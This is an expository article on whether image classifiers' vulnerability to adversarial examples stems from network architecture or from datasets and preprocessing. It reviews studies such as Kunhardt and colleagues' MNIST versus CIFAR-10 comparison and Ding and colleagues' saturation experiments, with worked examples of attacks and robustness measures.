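# Does adversarial vulnerability come from the network architecture or from the dataset and its preprocessing?

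## What is being asked, and what has to be held fixed to answer it?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "7" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. The change can be too small for a person to notice.

The size of the change needed to fool a network differs between networks and between datasets. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained one network to resist attacks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and another to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under the strongest attacks they ran, the MNIST network still labelled 89.3% of the test images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 45.8%, even though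 the attacker could change each MNIST pixel by almost ten times as much. The MNIST network was small, with two convolutional layers (layers that slide the same small filters across the image), while the CIFAR-10 network was a residual network, whose shortcuts carry signals past some of its layers. Because the images, the labels, the image size and the network all changed at once, we cannot tell from these results which of them mattered, or whether digits are easier to defend than photographs.

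The question is how much of such a gap comes from the architecture, meaning the network's layers, their sizes, and their connections, but not its learned weights. The rest may come from the images, the labels, or preprocessing, the fixed operations, such as resizing, that are applied to an image before it enters the network.

### A linear classifier in numbers

The simplest classifier that has adversarial examples multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score, and assigns a class according to the score's sign. Suppose an image has four pixels with values between 0 and 1, the weights are 2, −1, 3 and −2, and the constant is −1. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. For an image with pixel values 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 1 = 0.3, so the label is A.

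Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.05. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker decreases each pixel with a positive weight and increases each pixel with a negative weight.

| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Changed value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.10 |

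The score falls by 0.40, from 0.3 to −0.1, and the label flips to B. In general, the worst change of size ε shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.05 × 8. A change of the same size chosen without regard to the weights does far less. For instance, raising the first two pixels by 0.05 and lowering the last two by the same amount leaves the score unchanged.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large shift in a linear model's output. If an image has n pixel values, the average absolute weight is m, and each pixel value changes by at most ε, the largest possible shift is ε·m·n. With m fixed, this grows in proportion to n. When they attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, using ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

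They also argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave in much the same linear way around each image. That claim is disputable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in a test on trained networks, an image and its adversarial version did not lie in the same linear region, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The four-pixel classifier therefore shows how small changes can accumulate, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

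### Measuring the change and the damage

Calling a change small requires a measure of its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, which is 0.05 in the table above. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here 0.1. The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared ℓ2 norm divided by the number of pixel values, here 0.01 / 4 = 0.0025. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses the MSE because it gives the size of a change per pixel value, whatever the image's resolution.

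The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, and it has to be stated with a norm and a pixel scale. Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8 on that scale equals 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mądry and colleagues used that budget for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. The larger budget is reasonable for MNIST because almost every pixel is either ink or blank paper, and a person can still read a digit after a considerable change of contrast. A budget above 0.5 would be too large, because it would let an attacker turn any image into a uniform grey.

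*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples starting from an image that the classifier labels correctly. An altered image is an adversarial example if it lies within distance ε (the budget) of the original, keeps its pixel values in the permitted range, and receives a different label. Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under an attack with a given budget.

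*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, contrasts such fixed-budget measures with measures of the smallest change that causes an error. For the four-pixel image, that change is just over 0.3 / 8 = 0.0375 in the ℓ∞ norm. In the ℓ2 norm it is about 0.071, because a change can shift the score by at most its length times the length of the weight vector.

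Nobody can check every permitted change to an image of thousands of pixels, so researchers use attack algorithms to search for changes that make the network misclassify it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient of the network's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) with respect to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For the linear classifier, this gives exactly the change in the table. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. If a step leaves the permitted set, PGD moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. AutoAttack runs four attacks: two forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, a gradient-based attack called FAB that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs.

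An attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, with a drop of more than 10% in 13 of them.

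### What a robustness figure mixes together

Robust accuracy depends on five properties of the classifier and its data, and reported values can also differ because of how they were measured.

| Source of difference | What belongs to it | Example of a change in this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Types of layer, their connections and sizes | A wider version of the same network |
| Training recipe | Loss, length of training, pretraining, use of attacked images | Starting from weights learned on another dataset instead of random ones |
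| Image distribution | The statistics of the images | Drawings in place of photographs of the same ten classes |
| Task | The labels the network must assign | "Animal" or "vehicle" in place of the ten CIFAR-10 classes |
| Preprocessing | Grayscale conversion, resizing, copying one channel into three | The same photographs without colour |
| Measuring procedure | Attack, norm, budget, attack point | AutoAttack in place of FGSM |

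The attack point is the place in the pipeline where the attacker adds the perturbation, before or after preprocessing. It is one reason to treat preprocessing separately from the image distribution. Converting a colour photograph to grayscale changes its statistics, but the experimenter chose the conversion, and an attacker may be able to act before or after it. There is also empirical evidence for giving preprocessing its own row. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) compared attacks and defences on five image datasets and found that input size and contrast, both of which preprocessing can alter, played key roles in how well the attacks and defences worked.

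The training recipe can easily swamp everything else. Standard training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on clean images. Adversarial training attacks the images afresh at each step and lowers the loss on the results, which Mądry and colleagues write as a problem with two layers:

min over weights θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over permitted changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

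In adversarial training, the attacker solves the inner maximization, which PGD approximates, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a one-step version on MNIST, which cut one kind of network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. A comparison of two architectures is therefore of little use if only one of them was adversarially trained.

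The recipe also includes pretraining, in which a network first learns from another, usually larger dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers 40 pretrained networks, each fine-tuned with two adversarial losses under three protocols on six datasets. One loss did better overall, with a significant advantage in the large networks. Adversarial pretraining was the best choice when fine-tuning was limited, but its benefit shrank as networks grew. The recipe's effect therefore varies with the network, so it can't be removed by subtracting the same amount from every network.

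The measuring procedure can change which architecture looks better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists robust accuracies for ImageNet classifiers at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Under the PGD attack, a wide residual network scores 48.4% and XCiT-S12, an attention-based network, scores 46.0%. Under AutoAttack, the residual network drops to 42.4% and XCiT-S12 to 43.1%. On a sample of 1,000 images, XCiT-S12's lead amounts to seven images, too few to settle which network is better, but PGD alone would have put the residual network 2.4 points ahead.

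### Confounds and interactions

A confound is a factor that changes together with the one under study, so their effects cannot be told apart. The standards organisation ASTM describes confounding as "combining indistinguishably" the effect of one factor with that of another.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) shows how much a confound can distort an estimate of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. It uses classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the clean accuracy of 98 adversarially trained classifiers was on average 12.0 points below that of the best classifier with standard training. That comparison changes the architecture as well as the training. The gap was 7.6 points when each classifier was compared with a standard one of the same or a closely related architecture, and 7.9 points for the 41 classifiers with an exact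 match. About a third of the apparent loss from adversarial training therefore came from comparing different architectures.

Matching one factor is not always enough, because factors can interact, so that the effect of one depends on the level of another. The robust accuracies below are invented, and the four cells differ only in network and dataset.

| | Dataset P | Dataset Q | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
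| Network A | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Network B | 62% | 52% | 57% |
| Average | 66% | 46% | |

A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the levels of the other. The main effect of the dataset is 20 points in favour of P, and that of the architecture is 2 points in favour of B. The architecture effect is small because it averages two larger differences of opposite sign: A is 8 points better than B on P and 12 points worse on Q. A researcher who had only dataset P would therefore recommend A to someone working with Q, where B is better.

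Suppose one team reports 70% for network A on dataset P, another reports 52% for network B on dataset Q, and a reader wants to know how much of the 18-point gap is due to the data. Changing the dataset first lowers the figure by 30 points, and then changing the network raises it by 12. In the opposite order, changing the network lowers it by 8 points, and changing the dataset lowers it by another 10. Both orders give a net drop of 18 points, but because the factors interact, the share due to the architecture depends on which dataset is held fixed.

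### Why a comparison across datasets has to alter something

Training the same networks on both datasets would fill in all four cells, but a network generally needs input of a fixed shape. An MNIST image is 28 by 28 pixels with one channel, or 784 values. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 values. In a fully connected network, each first-layer unit has one weight per pixel value, so a network built for one dataset cannot take images from the other. Convolutional filters can slide over an image of any height and width, but they need a fixed number of channels, and many convolutional networks end in layers that require a fixed number of input values.

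When two datasets have images of different sizes or numbers of channels, using one network design on both can require changing either the first layer or the images. Changing the first layer alters the architecture, and changing the images adds preprocessing to one dataset that the other does not undergo. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) enlarged MNIST images to 32 by 32 pixels with three channels, which let them use the same networks, with the same initial weights, on both datasets.

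Holding the attack fixed is no simpler when images have different numbers of pixel values. If an attack can change every value by up to 0.1, the maximum ℓ2 length of the whole change is 0.1 times the square root of the number of values, which is 2.8 for an original MNIST image and about 5.5 for one in the CIFAR-10 format. The maximum MSE is 0.01 for both. If the experimenter fixes the ℓ2 budget instead, the MSE allowed on the larger image is about a quarter of that allowed on the smaller one. For an enlarged digit, the number of values to use depends on whether the attack comes before or after the enlargement, because an attacker who acts before it controls only the original 784 values.

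Three answers remain possible, and each predicts a different pattern of results when every network is tested on every dataset. If vulnerability comes mainly from the architecture, the same networks should be the most robust on every dataset, and robustness should differ more between networks than between datasets. Mądry and colleagues lean towards this answer, writing that for a given set of permitted changes to the input, the best attainable result of adversarial training depends entirely on the architecture, though their argument takes the data as given. If vulnerability comes mainly from the data, changing the dataset should make all networks more robust or all of them less robust. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that vulnerability is at least partly a property of the dataset. If both matter and interact, the ranking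 of networks, or the gaps between them, should change from one dataset to the next. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who varied image resolution across many networks, still described it as an open question whether vulnerability comes from data geometry or architecture.

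## What happened when the same networks were trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10?

Mądry and colleagues' networks reached 89.3% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, a gap too wide to be explained only by photographs being harder to classify. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* that the best clean accuracies on the two datasets differed by less than 3 points. The two robust networks differed by more than that on clean images, at 98.8% and 87.3%, but the attack widened the gap. The MNIST network kept about nine-tenths of its clean accuracy and the CIFAR-10 network about half.

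Those figures are now out of date. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten CIFAR-10 classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard as of March 2026, and one has a robust accuracy of 66.10% at the same budget of 8/255, under the stronger AutoAttack. Robustness still differs between datasets, however. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports adversarially trained models for five sets of medical images, all attacked with AutoAttack at 4/255. Their balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, ranged from 57% to 74%. The models also differed in accuracy on clean images, which affects which dataset looks most robust. PneumoniaMNIST has the highest accuracy under attack (73.9%), but OrganSMNIST keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy (92% against 88%).

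A fair comparison between datasets therefore requires training the same network on each and accounting for differences in clean accuracy. Kunhardt and colleagues tried to do both.

### The set-up

They used three architectures. LeNet is a small convolutional network from 1989, and ResNet50 is a residual network with 50 layers. The third, which they call FullyConnectedNet, has a single hidden layer of 7,500 units, each connected to every pixel value. They chose this size so that it would have roughly as many weights as ResNet50, about 23 million.

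For each architecture, the researchers drew 20 sets of random starting weights and used the same 20 sets for MNIST and CIFAR-10, so a lucky or unlucky start could not favour one dataset. They also kept each architecture's optimizer, learning rate, batch size and length of training the same on both datasets. They did not use adversarial training, data augmentation (such as random crops and flips) or the colour normalization that is usual for CIFAR-10.

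The training recipe differed between architectures. LeNet and FullyConnectedNet trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the training images, with an initial learning rate of 0.01. ResNet50 trained for 125 epochs with an initial rate of 0.1. The comparison between datasets is therefore better controlled than the comparison between networks.

Kunhardt and colleagues attacked every network with FGSM at six stages of training, using eight perturbation budgets from 0.0125 to 0.3. They attacked the MNIST digits in their enlarged, three-channel form, so FGSM could change as many values in each digit as in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

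### The measure R

To reduce each set of accuracies to one number, they plotted accuracy against budget and measured the area under the curve. If f(ε) is the accuracy under an attack of size ε, their measure of robustness over the interval from ε₀ to ε₁ is

R = [area under f from ε₀ to ε₁] / [f(ε₀) × (ε₁ − ε₀)]

The denominator is the area there would be if accuracy stayed at its starting value throughout the attack. With ε₀ = 0, that value is the clean accuracy. R is then 1 for a model that loses no accuracy and close to 0 for one that gets almost everything wrong as soon as the attack begins.

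Take two invented models:

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

The trapezoid rule joins A's points with straight lines, giving three strips with areas of 0.075, 0.045 and 0.0225, or 0.1425 in total. The full rectangle has an area of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so R = 0.1425 / 0.27 = 0.53. B's accuracy is two-thirds of A's at every budget, so the area under its curve and its full rectangle are both two-thirds of A's, and R is again 0.53. Each model therefore loses an average of 47% of its clean accuracy over the interval.

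Measures of this kind are still used. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) reports an area under the robust-accuracy curve for budgets from 0.05 to 0.35, and states that the metric is not new. The argument for such measures is that a single budget can mislead, and for that reason *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) preferred whole curves to single points when comparing eight CIFAR-10 models.

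Dividing by clean accuracy, however, can give a less accurate model a better score than a more accurate one, even when neither has any robustness left. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses is right 10% of the time. Suppose that even the weakest attack reduces two models to guessing. If the first had a clean accuracy of 99%, its R falls to 0.10 / 0.99 = 0.101. If the second had 80%, its R falls to 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. Kunhardt and colleagues warned that R would be misleading if two datasets had different numbers of classes, but did not discuss this case.

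The study's ResNet50 reached clean accuracies of roughly 99% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, so the flaw favours CIFAR-10 by about 0.02 and cannot have produced a lead for MNIST. It could matter for the study's smaller differences, some of which are no larger than 0.02. Guessing also doesn't set a lower limit, because attacks are designed to cause errors and can push accuracy below chance. Several of the study's R values are well under 0.1.

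R also depends on the interval chosen. Nine-tenths of the range from 0 to 0.3 lies above the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so for that dataset R mostly reflects attacks much larger than those in the usual tests.

### Digits against photographs

The MNIST networks were far more robust by this measure. The table gives R at the end of training, averaged over the 20 runs. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

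| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.097 | 0.423 | 5.4 |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.139 | 0.433 | 4.1 |
| FullyConnectedNet | 0.313 | 0.034 | 0.279 | 9.2 |

MNIST also led at every earlier stage that Kunhardt and colleagues tested, except that ResNet50 showed no significant difference between the datasets after one epoch.

Changing the dataset moved R by 0.38, averaged over the three networks. The best and worst networks were 0.18 apart, averaged over the two datasets. The data therefore mattered about twice as much as the architecture in this experiment, though three networks and two very different datasets are weak evidence for a general ratio. There is also some sign that the dataset's effect differs between networks, but the pattern depends on how we measure it. FullyConnectedNet has the smallest gap between datasets when measured as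 a difference and the largest when measured as a ratio.

The authors suspect that digits are easier to protect because they vary less than objects and because MNIST images lie in a lower-dimensional space, so a few components describe them well. They did not test either idea.

### Separating the images from the labels

To pull the effect of the pictures apart from that of the labels, Kunhardt and colleagues blended the two datasets into what they call Fusion images. Each pixel value is half the value from a digit and half the value from a photograph:

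F = 0.5 × M + 0.5 × C

One group of networks learned to name the digit in these pictures, and another learned to name the object. The pairings were random and changed throughout training, so a network was unlikely to see the same blend twice and could not learn that, say, sevens tend to go with trucks.

The networks were more robust when trained on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. For fully trained ResNet50s, R was 0.296 on MNIST and 0.084 on CIFAR-10, and for FullyConnectedNet it was 0.150 and 0.023. LeNet reached 0.255 on MNIST but never exceeded 0.09 on CIFAR-10 after the first epoch. The exception was the first epoch, when neither LeNet nor ResNet50 showed a significant difference between the two tasks and results varied widely from run to run.

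The images also affected robustness. Networks that classified digits were less robust on Fusion images than on MNIST at every stage except ResNet50's first epoch. Networks that classified objects were generally less robust on Fusion images than on CIFAR-10. This was true of FullyConnectedNet at every stage, and of the other two networks at every stage except epochs 1 and 50, when there was no significant difference.

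For ResNet50, R is 0.572 on MNIST. Blending CIFAR-10 photographs into the digits lowers it to 0.296, and classifying the object instead of the digit in these blended images lowers it further to 0.084. Removing the digits, which leaves the original CIFAR-10 photographs, raises R to 0.139.

Besides adding clutter, blending halves the contrast between ink and paper. In an MNIST image, the two differ by almost the full range from 0 to 1. If the photograph's pixel is 0.4, for example, blending turns ink into 0.7 and paper into 0.2. A budget of 0.1 is then a fifth of the contrast instead of a tenth, so even a network that ignored the photograph would in effect face an attack twice as large. Some of the fall from 0.572 to 0.296 may therefore come from the lost contrast, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the clutter.

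The comparison of tasks avoids this problem because both groups of networks were given the same kind of picture. But the task also determines which half of the picture matters. A network classifying digits can rely on high-contrast strokes, while one classifying objects has to use the fainter detail of a photograph. So the result is good evidence that changing the labels can change robustness even when the pictures stay the same, but weaker evidence that object recognition is fragile in itself.

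### Was ResNet50 really the most robust?

At the end of training, ResNet50 had the highest R on both datasets, LeNet came next and FullyConnectedNet was last. Kunhardt and colleagues write that ResNet50 appeared to be the most robust network regardless of the stage of learning. Their own tables do not support the second half of that claim. On MNIST, LeNet was ahead at all four of the stages that the two networks share:

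| Epoch | LeNet, MNIST | ResNet50, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet50, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.438 | 0.243 | 0.156 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 0.375 | 0.054 | 0.073 |
| 25 | 0.540 | 0.413 | 0.050 | 0.067 |
| 50 | 0.544 | 0.405 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
| Last (300 or 125) | 0.521 | 0.572 | 0.097 | 0.139 |

ResNet50 finished ahead because its R rose sharply between epochs 100 and 125, from 0.487 to 0.572 on MNIST and from 0.076 to 0.139 on CIFAR-10. At epoch 100, its R was still below that of the fully trained LeNet on both datasets. The networks also differed in learning rate and training length, so their ranking is weak evidence about the architectures themselves. FullyConnectedNet's last place is more reliable, because it finished well behind the other two on both datasets.

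### Training on one dataset and then the other

The authors also took the fully trained networks and trained them again on the other dataset, to see whether robustness would carry over.

Training on CIFAR-10 first did not generally make the networks more robust on MNIST. LeNet was less robust at every stage than a LeNet trained on MNIST alone. ResNet50 was more robust at the first epoch and showed no difference afterwards. FullyConnectedNet was less robust up to epoch 50 and slightly more robust at epochs 150 and 300.

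Switching from MNIST to CIFAR-10 again had mixed effects on robustness. LeNet was slightly more robust at every stage except the first epoch. ResNet50 was less robust at the first and last epochs and otherwise unchanged. FullyConnectedNet was more robust early in training and less robust later. Kunhardt and colleagues take these differences between networks as a hint that the effect of architecture depends on the dataset and task.

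All of these effects were small by the end of training. The largest was ResNet50's fall from 0.139 to 0.115 on CIFAR-10, which is about the size of the distortion that R's treatment of chance can cause. Because the 20 runs agree closely, even tiny differences pass a significance test, such as FullyConnectedNet's late drop in R of less than 0.003 on CIFAR-10. The dataset a network was trained on last mattered much more than the one it was trained on first. Networks that finished on MNIST were more robust than those that finished on CIFAR-10, for every architecture and at every stage.

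### The weakness of a single-step attack

All the results above come from FGSM attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise researchers never to use FGSM as their only attack. Kunhardt and colleagues knew of this advice but used FGSM alone because it was strong enough to fool their networks in preliminary runs and needs much less computation than PGD, a considerable saving in a study with 360 trained networks, each attacked at six stages. They also argued that strong attacks were unnecessary because they were not proposing a defence.

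The last argument is partly convincing. Carlini and colleagues describe gradient masking as one of the main dangers. In gradient masking, a defence makes the gradient point in a useless direction, so FGSM fails even though adversarial examples are close by. Networks without a defence are less likely to have this problem. But the study compares how far accuracy falls on the two datasets, so it matters whether FGSM misses more adversarial examples on one than on the other.

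A one-step attack such as FGSM can miss many adversarial examples. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) tested undefended networks against both FGSM and PGD, which takes multiple steps. On MNIST, accuracy was 9.2% under FGSM and zero under PGD. On CIFAR-10, it was 55.2% under FGSM, with a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, and 2.6% under PGD. The PGD attack on CIFAR-10 took 12 steps of size 1 and may have had a larger budget, which would account for part of that drop, but FGSM clearly made the networks look more robust than they were.

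Some of the study's CIFAR-10 accuracy curves also rise at large budgets, which the authors attribute to saturated images and a drift towards chance performance. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.3 may also change it by only 0.1. One of the basic checks listed by Carlini and colleagues is that a larger budget should always make the attack more successful. Where the curve rises, FGSM misses adversarial examples that a smaller step would have found, so R is too high.

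A stronger attack, such as PGD, could only lower the R values. The final CIFAR-10 values are all at most 0.139, so they have little room to fall, while the MNIST values are between 0.31 and 0.57. The gap could therefore shrink a lot under PGD but could not grow by much. Its size is much less certain than its direction, which has some independent support. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks also did better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 under PGD, though they used a different network for each dataset.

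Kunhardt and colleagues listed PGD and a gradient-free attack as next steps, but there is no sign that they published the results. They posted a single version of the study in February 2021, and the first author's website still lists it as under review for a conference that year.

### The digits were not quite the original digits

The most important caveat for the question of architecture versus data is that altering MNIST may itself have made the networks less robust. Kunhardt and colleagues enlarged the MNIST images and converted them to three channels, but left CIFAR-10 unchanged. They chose to alter MNIST because digits are simple images, so enlarging them was unlikely to reduce clean accuracy. In preliminary runs, however, networks trained on the altered digits were less robust than networks trained on the original ones. They could not determine whether the conversion was entirely responsible,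 because the two versions of MNIST had needed different architectures.

For a network like FullyConnectedNet, the cause is hard to find because converting the MNIST images changes the image size, the number of channels and the network all at once, although the digits and their labels stay the same. With 7,500 hidden units, the network has about 5.9 million weights in its first layer for original MNIST images and 23 million for converted ones. Copying the channels might matter because it gives an attacker three values to change where the original image has one, but the larger first layer or the enlargement of the image might matter too.

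The paper describes the difference as insignificant compared with the others it reports, but gives no figure for it. Those other differences range from less than 0.003 to 0.433, so this claim is more reassuring for the larger ones than for the smaller ones.

The main result holds even if the conversion reduced robustness. Networks trained on the converted digits were less robust than those trained on the originals, but still much more robust than those trained on photographs. If the conversion caused the drop, the lead over photographs would have been even larger without it. The comparison of tasks on Fusion images is also fairly safe, since every network there received converted digits, although only the networks classifying digits had to rely on them.

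The differences need not come only from the image distribution and the task, because not everything else was held fixed. One dataset went through preprocessing that the other did not, and either that preprocessing or the larger first layer that accompanied it affected robustness. If the preprocessing was responsible, robustness can change while the digits and labels stay the same. If the larger first layer was responsible, the effect is architectural, even though the change looks like a technicality. The measured gap of 0.28 to 0.43 therefore includes a contribution of unknown size that does not come from the difference between digits and photographs.

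Converting CIFAR-10 to grayscale instead would have let networks with one input channel take both datasets without copied channels, though the authors would still have had to match 28 by 28 pixels to 32 by 32. But removing colour, which may help a network recognize objects, might have lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. It would also have meant comparing digits with grey photographs, a different image distribution from the one they set out to study.

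They could also have converted the CIFAR-10 photographs to greyscale and then copied the single channel three times, as they did with the MNIST digits. Both datasets would then have gone through the same copying, with no change to the networks or their starting weights. This would not have explained the preliminary result, which arose within MNIST. Explaining that result would require changing the size of the digits, the number of channels and the first layer one at a time.

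## Does the dataset change robustness when the architecture stays the same?

Kunhardt and colleagues compared two datasets that differ in almost every respect, so their results cannot show which property of the images made the digits easier to defend. Two years earlier, Ding and colleagues had kept the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and altered only the pixel values, in ways that mostly leave a picture recognizable. They trained the same network from scratch on each altered version and tested each trained network on the version it had learned from, so none of the effects below come from showing a network unfamiliar images.

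### Why clean error can stay the same while robust error changes

Some changes to an image can be undone exactly. For example, if every pixel value x becomes 0.5x + 0.25, subtracting 0.25 and doubling the result brings back the original. Such a change cannot affect the lowest clean error that any classifier could reach, because a classifier for the new images can undo the change and then apply the best classifier for the old ones. It can still affect the lowest robust error, because undoing the change can also enlarge an attacker's perturbation. If an attacker adds 0.03 to a pixel of the new image, undoing the change doubles that to 0.06.

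Ding and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose an image has d pixel values, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and there are two classes. In one version of the task, the label depends on whether the first pixel is above 0.5. In the other, it depends on whether the sum of all the pixels is above d/2. An invertible map turns the classes of one version into those of the other, and in both versions a classifier that knows the rule makes no mistakes on clean images. Under an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the robust errors of these two perfect classifiers are

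- first-pixel rule: 2ε
- sum rule: at least 1 − 1/(4dε²)

For an image in the CIFAR-10 format and the usual budget, d is 3,072 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031. The robust error is 6.3% under the first-pixel rule, because an attacker can flip only images whose first pixel is within ε of the threshold. Under the sum rule it is at least 91.7%. The true figure is close to 100%, because the sum has a mean of 1,536 and a standard deviation of only 16, and an attacker who moves every pixel by ε shifts it by 96. Tiny changes to many pixels add up here as they do in the linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues.

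Both figures describe the classifier with the lowest clean error, which is not necessarily the most robust one. Under the sum rule, a classifier that gives every image the same label is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so it makes fewer errors under attack than the perfect classifier does.

Random images are hard to defend more generally. Ding and colleagues calculate that with ten equally common classes, an attacker can fool any perfectly accurate classifier on at least 94% of random images with a change whose ℓ2 length is 0.5. This change is very small, since two random images with 3,072 values are typically about 23 apart. But real images are very different from random noise, and Ding and colleagues also found a dataset that is easy to defend.

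### Digits that can be defended with a proof

Ding and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on a version of MNIST with every pixel rounded to 0 or 1. They used a method by Wong and Kolter that can prove, for a given image, that no permitted change would make the network mislabel it. The network's clean accuracy was 97.65%. Its certified error, the share of test images without such a proof, was 3.00%, compared with 37.70% with the same method on the original MNIST images.

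A certified error is an upper limit on the true robust error, because the method may fail to find a proof for an image whose label no attack could change. The 37.70% therefore overstates how vulnerable the original digits are. In the same paper, a network adversarially trained on these digits still labelled 95.1% of them correctly under PGD. The 3.00% is more informative because it holds against any attack within the budget.

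Rounded digits are easy to defend because an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most and lower a white one to 0.7 at most. A network that first rounds each pixel at 0.5 therefore recovers the unaltered image. The original digits have grey pixels along the edges of the strokes, and an attacker can push some of those across the threshold.

### Starker photographs and softer digits

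MNIST images are mostly black and white, while CIFAR-10 photographs use the whole range of values. Ding and colleagues moved each dataset towards the other. For the photographs they used an operation called saturation, which pushes pixel values away from mid-grey:

new value = 0.5 + 0.5 × sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At level p = 2 the image does not change. Higher levels push light pixels towards white and dark pixels towards black, and at an infinite level every pixel is one or the other. Levels below 2 pull pixel values towards mid-grey. Two wide residual networks were trained on each version, one with standard training and one with PGD adversarial training. The adversarially trained network was then attacked with PGD at a budget of 8/255.

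| Saturation level | A pixel of 0.6 becomes | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 0.60 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 0.83 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 0.91 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| 64 | 0.98 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
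| Infinite | 1.00 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

From the original images to level 16, robust accuracy rose by 36 points, while the clean accuracy of the same networks fell by 5.5 points. (The paper's text gives 79.7% and 80.0% for level 16, but in its detailed results those figures belong to the highest levels.) At level 16, the attack could change the network's answer, whether right or wrong, on only 1.6% of the images. Nearly all the remaining errors were mistakes the network also made on clean images.

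The fall in clean accuracy suggests that the networks became robust by relying on the pattern of dark and light pixels. At level 16, hardly any pixel is close enough to mid-grey for a change of 8/255 to turn it from dark to light, so an attacker can alter the shades within each half of the range but can barely alter the pattern. A network that used only the pattern would be about as accurate as one trained on fully saturated images, which contain no other information. This is consistent with the clean accuracies, which are 79.9% for the adversarially trained network at level 16 and 80.3% for standard training on fully saturated images.

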